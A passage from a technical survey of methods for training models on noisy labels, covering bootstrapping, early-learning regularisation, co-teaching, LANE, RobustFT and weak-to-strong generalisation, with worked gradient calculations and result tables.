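In 2014, Reed and colleagues proposed bootstrapping, one of the mixtures introduced in the first section. It trains the model on a mixture of the given label and the model's current prediction, with weight α on the prediction. The prediction can be the model's full set of probabilities (a soft target) or a probability of 1 for its top answer (a hard target). In the first section's example, α is 0.2 and a review is labelled "negative", but the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. The soft target for "positive" is therefore 0.18, and the hard target is 0.2. Supposing the label is wrong, the table shows how strongly training pushes the score for "positive", compared with the same review correctly labelled.

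| Training target | Push from the wrong label | Push from the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 0.90 down | 0.10 up |
| Soft mixture | 0.72 down | 0.08 up |
| Hard mixture | 0.70 down | 0.10 up |

If the target stays fixed during each update, the soft mixture weakens both pushes by exactly a fifth, which is much like training more slowly and does nothing to favour correct labels. The hard mixture does favour them, but the model still learns the wrong label. Once the probability of "positive" falls below 0.5, the model's top prediction is "negative" and the whole target matches the wrong label. With two classes, α must be above 0.5 to prevent this. With a hard target and an α of 0.6, the probability of "positive" for the review settles at 0.6. But at that setting, the model can also override the correct label on any review it misclassifies.

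### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues leave the label alone and add a term that rewards the model for agreeing with its own past predictions. For each example, they keep a running average t of the model's probabilities and update it during training:

new t = β × old t + (1 − β) × p

Here β is a number below 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. The loss over N examples is

cross-entropy + (λ/N) × Σₙ log(1 − Σᵢ pᵢtᵢ)

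The inner sum is close to 1 when the model confidently repeats what it predicted before, which makes the logarithm strongly negative and lowers the loss. The gradient for the score of class i is

pᵢ − yᵢ − λ × pᵢ × (tᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ)/(1 − Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ)

The first two terms are the ordinary gradient. The last term raises the score of whichever class the model favoured earlier.

In the earlier example of 100 positive reviews, 40 of them labelled "negative", ordinary training stalled at a probability of 0.6 for "positive". At that point, each correct label pushes up by 0.4 and each wrong one pushes down by 0.6. If the running average is also 0.6 and λ is 3, the extra term adds an upward push of 0.3 on every review, so each correct label now pushes up by 0.7 and each wrong one pushes down by 0.3. The model therefore keeps learning what the positive reviews have in common. When the probability and the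 running average are both 0.9, the extra push is 1.2, which more than cancels the downward push of 0.9 from a wrong label.

This works only if the early prediction is fairly confident. With two classes and a running average equal to the current prediction, the extra push is λ × (p − 0.5), where p is the probability the model gives the true class. With λ = 3, the push outweighs a wrong label only if p is above 0.75. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the divergence between predictions and the running average, but the model then overfitted the averages.

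They compared the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several methods from earlier sections, using the same network and averaging over five random draws of the noise. In the columns marked "similar class", all mislabelled images from a given class have the same wrong label.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% random | CIFAR-10, 80% random | CIFAR-10, 40% similar class | CIFAR-100, 40% random | CIFAR-100, 40% similar class |
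|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 53.8% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| Bootstrapping | 82.2% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Forward correction | 83.3% | 54.6% | 83.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 64.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 89.2% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

Bootstrapping barely improved on cross-entropy, as the calculation above suggests for soft targets. Early-learning regularisation did best throughout. It also helped with real errors, though less, raising accuracy on Clothing1M from 69.1% to 72.9%. A version with two networks, averaged weights and blended training images reached 74.8%, close to the 75.2% that Patrini and colleagues got by training only on 50,000 checked images.

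The main results measure only accuracy, but the gradient gives reason to expect overconfidence. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the net push is upwards even when the label is wrong. The running average then rises with the prediction, and because the added term has no lower limit, nothing stops the probability from approaching 1. If 80% of a certain kind of review are truly positive, the method pushes the model's probability past 0.8 towards 1 even when every label is correct. For the "Africa" stories, it would preserve the early wrong answer despite the few correct labels.

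### Small-loss selection

Instead of changing the loss, one can leave suspicious examples out of training. Small-loss selection assumes that mislabelled examples have a higher loss than correctly labelled ones early in training. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this with two networks. For each small batch of examples:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example.
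2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, keeping a share that matches the estimated rate of correct labels.
3. Each network trains on the examples the other one picked.

With a batch of ten reviews and an estimated noise rate of 20%, each network passes the eight reviews with the lowest loss to the other. The exchange matters because a network that has memorised a wrong label has a low loss on it and would keep selecting it, whereas the other network may not have memorised that label.

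The method can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a hard example. The sarcastic review in the previous section, whose correct label "positive" gets a probability of only 0.01, can have the same loss as a plainly negative review wrongly labelled "positive". If the network discards the sarcastic review each time, it never learns to read sarcasm. Liu and colleagues add that the remaining examples are mostly easy ones with small gradients, so the network learns slowly from them. They also note that these examples may be too uniform for the model to do well on new data.

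In the BERT experiments described earlier, a high loss identified random errors much better than rule-based ones. Zhu also tested co-teaching and gave it the true noise rate. The table shows the AUROC for telling wrong labels from right ones by their loss.

| Data and errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| English news, 70% random errors | 0.957 | 0.901 |
| Yorùbá news, rule-based errors | 0.766 | 0.678 |
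| Hausa news, rule-based errors | 0.652 | 0.622 |

On the Hausa data, the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones not much better than chance (0.5), so a filter based on it would discard many correct labels and keep many wrong ones. Co-teaching made the separation worse in all three cases.

Selection should also make the model more confident. In the earlier film-review example, 77% of the labels on a certain kind of review are "positive" and the true share is 95%. Removing every label that contradicts the model leaves only "positive" ones, so the model learns a probability near 1. The same would happen if 77% were the true share and the minority labels were all correct, because the filter removes genuine uncertainty as well as errors.

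DivideMix, a later method that also uses two networks, keeps the text or image of a suspicious example but replaces its label with one the networks predict. In results that Liu and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 with 50% random label noise, the best accuracies were 79.4% for ordinary training, 85.7% for a refined version of co-teaching and 94.6% for DivideMix.

### Confirmation bias

When a model supplies its own labels, it can reinforce its own errors, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. Zhu describes this problem in self-training, where a teacher model learns from noisy labels and then relabels the data for a student. The usual safeguard is to keep only the labels the teacher is confident about. Zhu found this effective on easy tasks but unreliable on hard ones, where the teacher had already learned many errors with high confidence.

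In the "Africa" example, the teacher gives all the affected business stories the wrong topic with a confidence of 0.9, so a filter that requires a confidence of 0.8 keeps them all. In the original data, 10% of these stories had the correct label. After relabelling, none do, so the student learns to answer "Africa" with a probability near 1. Its accuracy on these stories is still zero, and it is more confident than the teacher.

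Zhu proposes meta self-refinement, which uses a small set of correct labels to adjust the teacher model. At each step, a copy of the student trains briefly on the teacher's labels and is tested on the correct ones. The teacher is then updated in the direction that would have improved the copy's result, and the real student trains on the teacher's revised labels. This method matched or beat the best existing methods on eight text tasks. The correct labels are essential because they contain information about the errors that neither model could get from its own predictions.

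### LANE and confusable labels

*LANE* (Sosea and Caragea, 2026) applies the idea to text classification with many similar labels. It keeps every example but gives suspicious ones less weight. The measure of suspicion is based on the margin, which is the score of the given label minus the highest score among the other labels. The margin is negative when the model scores another label higher than the given one.

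A second network estimates how similar the two competing labels are, and LANE divides a negative margin by that estimate. In one example, a sentence is labelled "fear", which the model scores at 1.2, while it scores "anger" at 1.8. The margin is −0.6, and because fear and anger are similar, LANE changes it only to −0.67. In another example, the competing label is "trust", which also scores 1.8 but is less similar to fear, and the margin becomes −1.15.

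LANE averages the adjusted margins over training so far. If an example's average m is below the mean μ of all the negative averages, its weight in the loss is

exp(−(m − μ)²/(2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of those averages. All other examples have a weight of 1. If μ is −0.7 and σ² is 0.1, the sentence at −0.67 keeps its full weight and the one at −1.15 gets 0.36. A hard but correct example can still lose weight, but LANE rarely removes it altogether.

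Sosea and Caragea tested LANE with BERT on ten datasets, first with the original labels and then with added errors. In a further test on five of the datasets, they made errors between similar labels more likely, apparently at the same error rate of 20%. The scores below are F1 for the three emotion datasets and accuracy for the two review datasets.

| Dataset | BERT, original labels | LANE, original labels | BERT, 20% random errors | LANE, 20% random errors | BERT, similar-label errors | LANE, similar-label errors |
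|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 58.5 | 60.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| GoEmotions | 63.6 | 66.5 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 57.2 | 61.4 |
| CancerEmo | 75.8 | 78.2 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| SST-5 film reviews | 56.3 | 58.9 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 65.9 | 69.2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 67.4 |

LANE improved on BERT every time, including on the original labels, where it gained an average of about 2.6 points over all ten datasets. It is hard to explain why BERT scored far worse with random errors than with errors towards similar labels, since the latter should do more harm, as they did for Laya. BERT's fall from 58.5 to 11.6 is also hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' result, in which BERT lost only about 10% in accuracy with 70% of its labels wrong. With 40% random errors, Sosea and Caragea's ordinary BERT failed to train on any of the ten datasets,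 so perhaps it needed different settings.

LANE beat the best of four competing methods by only 0.2 to 0.9 points on the test with similar-label errors, which is closer to how people make mistakes. Training with LANE takes about 1.8 times as much computation as training ordinary BERT. Sosea and Caragea report only F1 and accuracy, so LANE's effect on calibration is unclear.

### Relabelling whole answers with RobustFT

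Margins and class probabilities are of little use when the label is a written answer. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, have the language model check and rewrite its training answers before fine-tuning. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. A checker compares both answers with the label and marks the example as reliable or suspicious.
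2. For each suspicious example, the model answers again with the most similar reliable examples (three by default) in its prompt.
3. A reviewer, also a language model, combines this answer with the reasoned one into a new label.
4. The method keeps the half of the new labels for which the model's answer in step 2 had the highest average token probability, and fine-tunes on these plus the reliable examples.

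The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on five question sets covering general knowledge (MMLU and ARC), biomedicine (PubMedQA), reading with arithmetic (DROP) and financial sentiment (FPB). The three figures in each cell are for training with 30%, 50% and 70% of the labels wrong.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
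| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy labels was usually worse than no fine-tuning. RobustFT avoided the damage, but its gains over the original model were mostly 1 to 5 points. For FPB with 70% wrong labels, Luo and colleagues give RobustFT's score as 76.2 in one table and 73.2 in another, and the lower figure would put it below the original model. They don't report results for fine-tuning on correct labels, so it isn't clear how much the model could have learned from the data.

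RobustFT's checker may limit what the model can learn. Suppose 30% of the labels on four-option questions are wrong at random, the model answers 65% of questions correctly, and the checker accepts a label only if it matches the model's answer. It then accepts 49% of the labels, of which only 7% are wrong. But 48% of the labels it marks as suspicious are correct, all on questions the model got wrong. The model has most to learn from these labels, and RobustFT may replace them with the model's own mistakes, although the reasoning and the similar examples can help it keep some of them.

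A simpler method, in which the model selects its own training examples, scored below the original model in 14 of 15 tests, so the checks in RobustFT seem to matter. Without the checker, accuracy on MMLU with 30% wrong labels fell from 68.2% to 65.3%, the same as before fine-tuning, and without the final selection it fell to 65.7%. Removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Luo and colleagues found lower perplexity after RobustFT and interpret this as a sign of "more confident and reliable predictions". Low perplexity means that the model gives high probabilities to its tokens, but its answers may be correct less often than those probabilities imply. A model fine-tuned on the answers it was already surest of would probably become more confident whether those answers were right or wrong. To find out whether RobustFT makes a model overconfident, one would have to compare the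 model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Limited capacity

Memorising many unrelated errors requires a model to change in many different ways, so restricting those changes might prevent memorisation. LoRA, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, limits the change to each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8, which means the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

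*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) found LoRA and similar methods generally more resistant to label noise than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20 to 60%. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the narrow update, which leaves less room for memorisation. The paper's account of their work does not cover calibration.

Limited capacity is a weak defence on its own. The ordinary fine-tuning in the RobustFT experiments used LoRA and made only two passes over the data, yet MMLU accuracy fell to 37.3% when 70% of the labels were wrong. Some of the accuracy lost on PubMedQA and FPB at that error rate has another cause. Both have three possible answers, so if the errors are spread evenly, each wrong answer appears on 35% of the examples and the right one on only 30%. Limiting memorisation can't help when the correct answer is no longer the most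 common label. It also helps little against a systematic error such as the "Africa" rule, because even a small update can store a single pattern.

Training on fewer examples also leaves fewer errors to memorise, and a language model that already has the skill may not need many examples. In translation, Zhu found that fine-tuning on 32 high-quality examples gave better results than on 1,024 medium-quality ones.

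## Letting a stronger model disagree with a weaker supervisor

RobustFT, described in the previous section, let a language model overrule its training labels based on what it already knew. The case for doing this is stronger when the model is more capable than whoever supplies the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied that situation at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned about future models whose work is too complicated for people to judge, such as a million lines of difficult code. They had no such model, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and trained a much larger model on the small model's labels.

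### The experiment and its measure

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels the other half.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

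They score the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 10/30, or one third. A student that exactly copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The supervisor labelled these with probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. The second was chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move. The third was reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot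 answers a person preferred.

### What plain fine-tuning recovers

Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

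Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned most of what the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. They support this with a test in which putting five weakly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, worked about as well as plain fine-tuning or better for the largest models.

It also points to a weakness of PGR, which counts anything the student could already do as a gain from training. In chess, some students trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning, yet their PGR could still be positive.

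### Overfitting before the first pass ends

With unlimited data, training with cross-entropy loss would turn the student into a copy of its supervisor, so the student's advantage depends on not fitting the labels too well. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student was learning the kinds of mistake its supervisor makes, which carry over to new examples. Memorisation can't explain the fall, because the student hadn't yet seen any example twice.

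To measure how much overfitting to the weak labels hurt performance, Burns and colleagues used the true labels to find the best point in training. They call this "cheating", since anyone who had the true labels would simply train on them. On the language tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 15 percentage points higher at the best point than at the end of training. Early stopping on the weak labels still left PGR about 10 points below the best point, as one would expect if the validation labels contain the same systematic errors. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point added about 5 points.

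Burns and colleagues also tried several remedies from earlier sections (stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA and generalised cross-entropy) and found no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning. These results are preliminary because they didn't tune each method carefully. They are still plausible, since such methods mainly make it harder to fit individual labels, and the student's problem was a pattern in the labels.

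### The auxiliary confidence loss

Their most successful method on the language tasks adds a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for keeping to its own answer:

(1 − α) × cross-entropy with the weak label + α × cross-entropy with the student's hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability for "yes" is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, this is the same as training on a single mixed target:

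target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α is 0.5. The student's prediction hardens to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Plain fine-tuning would push the student's score for "yes" down with a strength of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, until its answer changed to "no". The mixed target pushes it down with a strength of only 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15, and the push stops when the probability reaches 0.65, where the answer is still "yes".

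In this case the student ends up less confident in "yes" than it started, but much more confident than its supervisor. With an α of 0.75, the target would be 0.825, and the student would become slightly more confident than it started.

Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learned only from the weak labels at the start. They reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the predictions hardened to 1, matching the balance of "yes" and "no" in their data. If the student's probabilities in a batch of four are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the threshold falls between 0.9 and 0.8. The 0.8 therefore hardens to 0, and the target in the example above becomes 0.15 instead of 0.65.

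The balancing keeps a student that leans towards "yes" from reinforcing that answer everywhere. It made little difference on most datasets and a large difference on a few. But it requires an estimate of how common each answer is, and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only when there are few possible answers.

This is the hard form of bootstrapping from the previous section, with a soft label and a moving threshold. Bootstrapping barely improved on cross-entropy in that section's image experiments. The results probably differ because those networks had to learn the task from the noisy labels, whereas a pretrained language model can also use knowledge it already has.

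### Where the loss helped and where it failed

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they matched the true labels better than the weak labels they had trained on. They also overfitted less. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, choosing the stopping point with the true labels instead of the weak labels added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning.

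The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where the student was close to the supervisor in size, or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. For chess, the best method was a chain in which the smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, and so on up to the largest. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping too, but it doesn't involve mixed targets. For reward modelling, the best method was to first fine-tune the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

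In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the confidence loss on other models. The student was Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. On SciQ, which consists of science questions, the loss raised PGR by about 15 points with either supervisor. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it raised PGR from 17.6% to 32.9% with Qwen-1.8B, which was right 78.9% of the time, but lowered it from 3.9% to −10.8% with GPT-2, which was right 64.9% of the time. The negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

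That failure came with the larger gap between supervisor and student, where Burns and colleagues had found the confidence loss most useful. When the two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If a supervisor is right on 65 of 100 questions, and its student disagrees with it on 20 and is right on 15 of those, the student scores 65 + 15 − 5 = 75. If the student is right on only 8 of the 20, it scores 65 + 8 − 12 = 61. Lang and colleagues' student scored 62.2% with the confidence loss, below the 64.9% of its supervisor, GPT-2, so it must have been wrong in most of their disagreements. GPT-2's labels may have been too poor to show the student what the task was, in which case the loss reinforced its misunderstanding of the task.

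How well the loss works therefore depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. The loss uses only the weak labels and the student's own predictions, so training can reinforce the student's mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias. Someone who has only weak labels can't easily tell whether this is happening or whether the student is correcting the supervisor's errors.

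### Why the loss raises confidence when label smoothing lowers it

Label smoothing and the confidence loss both take some probability away from the given label. Smoothing spreads it evenly over all answers, while the confidence loss moves it to the answer the student already rates most likely. For the weak label of 0.3, smoothing at a rate of 0.1 gives a target of 0.32, so the student still learns to answer "no". Smoothing therefore can't correct a systematic error, but the confidence loss can if the student's initial answer is right.

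The drawback appears on uncertain questions. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on one kind of question, and the student also leans towards "yes".

| Training | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing at 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Weak label alone | 0.70 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.925 |

If "yes" is correct for 95% of these questions, the supervisor is underconfident and the confidence loss corrects most of the error. If "yes" is correct for 70%, the weak labels were already calibrated, and the loss makes the student overconfident by 15 to 23 points. If "yes" is correct for only 20%, both models make the same mistake. In that case, a system that answers only when its confidence is above 0.8 would abstain after plain fine-tuning but give the wrong answer after training with the confidence loss. The 70% case may be common, since Burns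 and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated.

The mixed target at least limits how far training pushes the model's probability. With a weak label of 0.7 and an α of 0.75, the limit is 0.925, whereas early-learning regularisation could push the probability to 1.

These are calculations, and direct measurements of calibration exist only for simpler losses. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia students to predict which of two chatbot answers people had judged less harmful, using a loss equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy. With the same supervisor, larger students tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). As the supervisor's size increased, the student's ECE first fell and then rose.

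Longer training brought the students closer to their supervisors in both accuracy and calibration. The smallest Pythia model had the lowest accuracy in its family, 92.45% when trained on correct labels, but the best ECE, 0.049. When it supervised larger Pythia models, more passes over the data lowered both their accuracy and their ECE. The largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, whose accuracy was 90.95%. Imitation improved calibration here because the supervisors were well calibrated, and a poorly calibrated supervisor would pass on its poor calibration in the same way. These supervisors were right more than 90% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels as poor as GPT-2's on BoolQ.

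Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. For two possible answers, the student's ECE is within

√(1 − e^(−d))

of the supervisor's ECE, where d is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the student's probabilities from the supervisor's. The limit is loose. Even when d is only 0.01, it allows a difference of 0.10, so a student whose supervisor has an ECE of 0.049 could have one of up to 0.15. The confidence loss deliberately increases this disagreement, which makes the guarantee weaker still.

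### Reverse KL divergence

Another way to make the student less constrained by weak labels is to replace the forward KL divergence in the loss with the reverse. Cross-entropy training minimises the forward divergence, D(w‖p), where w is the supervisor's probabilities and p is the student's. The reverse divergence is D(p‖w). Label smoothing and the confidence penalty also differ in the direction of their KL divergence.

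The same research group proposed the reversed loss in a second paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the forward loss forces a student to reproduce all of the supervisor's probabilities, including the unreliable small ones, whereas the reversed loss favours the answers the supervisor is sure of.

On a single question, both losses are lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's, so the difference lies in how strongly each one pushes on the way there. With two answers, the forward loss pushes the score for "yes" with a strength of p − w, and the reverse loss with a strength of

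p(1 − p) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(w/(1 − w))]

| Student's probability for "yes" | Weak label | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 up | 0.74 up |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 down | 0.36 down |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.69 down | 0.05 down |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 down | 0.09 down |

Under the reverse loss, an undecided student learns faster from a confident label, and a student that is already sure changes little when a label contradicts it. The reverse loss therefore protects the student's existing answers much as the confidence loss does, but without a threshold or an α to choose.

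The two losses also differ when a student has to give similar questions the same probability. Suppose the supervisor's labels for three such questions are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3. The forward loss is lowest at their average, 0.73. The reverse loss is lowest at 0.84, which comes from averaging their log-odds. If the weak labels are calibrated, the reverse loss makes the student overconfident.

The reverse loss can also give one extreme label too much influence. With labels of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.001, the forward loss gives 0.60 and the reverse loss gives 0.33, so a single confident mistake changes the answer under the reverse loss. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify extreme noise.

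The experiments compared the losses on two sets of human preferences, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, and averaged accuracy over three runs. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset. The experiments also tested reverse cross-entropy, which equals the reverse KL divergence plus the entropy of the student's prediction. Adding the entropy does the opposite of the confidence penalty, so on a single question this loss is lowest when the student is completely certain of the answer the supervisor favours. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 combinations. Adding the confidence loss improved results modestly, and it worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

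The gains also have some theoretical support. Yao and colleagues prove that a student trained with reverse KL is closer to the truth than its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer and that some setting of that layer would reproduce the true labels exactly, which they accept may not hold in practice. Their models were small and they compared only accuracy, so the overconfidence that the calculation predicts is still untested.

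### Selecting which weak labels to use

The methods so far use every weak label and change how much each one counts. If someone can tell which labels are wrong, it is simpler to leave those out. In early tests, Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's own confidence to choose which labels to keep. Keeping only the most confident 5 to 20% helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate.

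Lang and colleagues instead ask whether the student needs the label. They train a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the student knows the answer to a question, using another dataset on which they compare the student's answers with the correct ones. P(IK) was 99.6% for a question about which disease results when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, with "cancer" as the proposed answer, and 13.4% for a question about what forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain, with "acid snow" as the proposed answer.

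If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a mix of 90% the weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels of similar questions. For example, a weak label of 0.3 becomes 0.36 if that average is 0.9.

The table gives the PGR for the Qwen-14B student under each method.

| Supervisor and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective use of labels |
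|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 48.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 44.6% |

Selective use did best in every row, and reverse KL beat plain fine-tuning in every row, though sometimes by very little. The differences look larger in PGR than in accuracy. With Qwen-1.8B on SciQ, the supervisor is 9.6 accuracy points below the ceiling, so one point of accuracy equals more than ten points of PGR.

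The selective method also has the advantage of correct labels from another dataset, which the other methods lack. A comparison method that appears to train on those extra labels without selecting anything reached a PGR of 64.4% on SciQ with Qwen-1.8B. Most of the gain over plain fine-tuning may therefore come from the extra labels, and only the last 6 points from using the weak labels selectively.

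### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the supervisor's hidden states to estimate which of its labels are correct. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of a language model computes as the model produces an answer. Using a dataset with known answers, the researchers train a small network to take the last layer's hidden state at the end of an answer and predict whether the answer is correct. They then use this network to score the supervisor's labels on a new dataset, and fine-tune the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

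For general knowledge, they trained the network on one collection of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others. About 98% of the labels it selected were correct. For chess, they used separate puzzles from the same source, and about 95% of the selected labels were correct. The table shows average accuracy for the largest student in each of two model families, supervised by the smallest model in the same family. Every method trained on the same number of examples.

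| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
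| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The paper's title describes the results as "near-lossless". That is fair for the knowledge questions, where trusted labels were at least as good as correct ones in six of eight comparisons. But it overstates the results for chess with the OLMo2 models, where the student finished 13 points below one trained on correct labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure "recovery" from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy, so the two can't be compared. With random weak labels, the OLMo2-13B student gained 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points on the knowledge questions, a recovery of 12%. Its PGR would be 83%, but that figure would have been 81% before any training, so recovery gives a better idea of what the weak labels contributed.

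Surprisingly, Qwen3-14B played better chess after training on weak labels than on correct ones. One reason is that the puzzle collection's answers aren't always right. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked trusted moves that the collection marked as wrong, a chess engine often rated them above the official answer. But replacing those moves with the official ones lowered accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the network selected. It tended to select easier ones, but random puzzles of the same difficulty, with weak labels, gave only 35.9% accuracy, so difficulty doesn't explain the result at this size either.

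In practice, someone also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take a small sample of the new data for which the correct answers are known, and calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the supervisor's labels above a given score:

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

n is the number of sampled labels above that score, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is higher than the limit. With 500 such labels, 4% of them wrong, and a δ of 5%, the limit is 9.5%. With a target of at most 10% errors, the rule kept 16.1% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed below the target. Strictly, the formula holds for one score chosen in advance, and trying many scores until one passes makes it less reliable.

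Trust functions need labelled data of the same form as the new task. For instance, they worked less well when the researchers moved them from multiple-choice questions to chess. If nobody can label similar questions, which is the situation that worried Burns and colleagues, there is nothing to train the network on.

### Human errors may be easier to copy

In all these experiments, a small model supervises a large student model. Burns and colleagues point out that this may make the problem look easier than it is. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it has had a lot of practice at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, but little at predicting a small model's mistakes. A student with human supervisors could therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could have given a better one.

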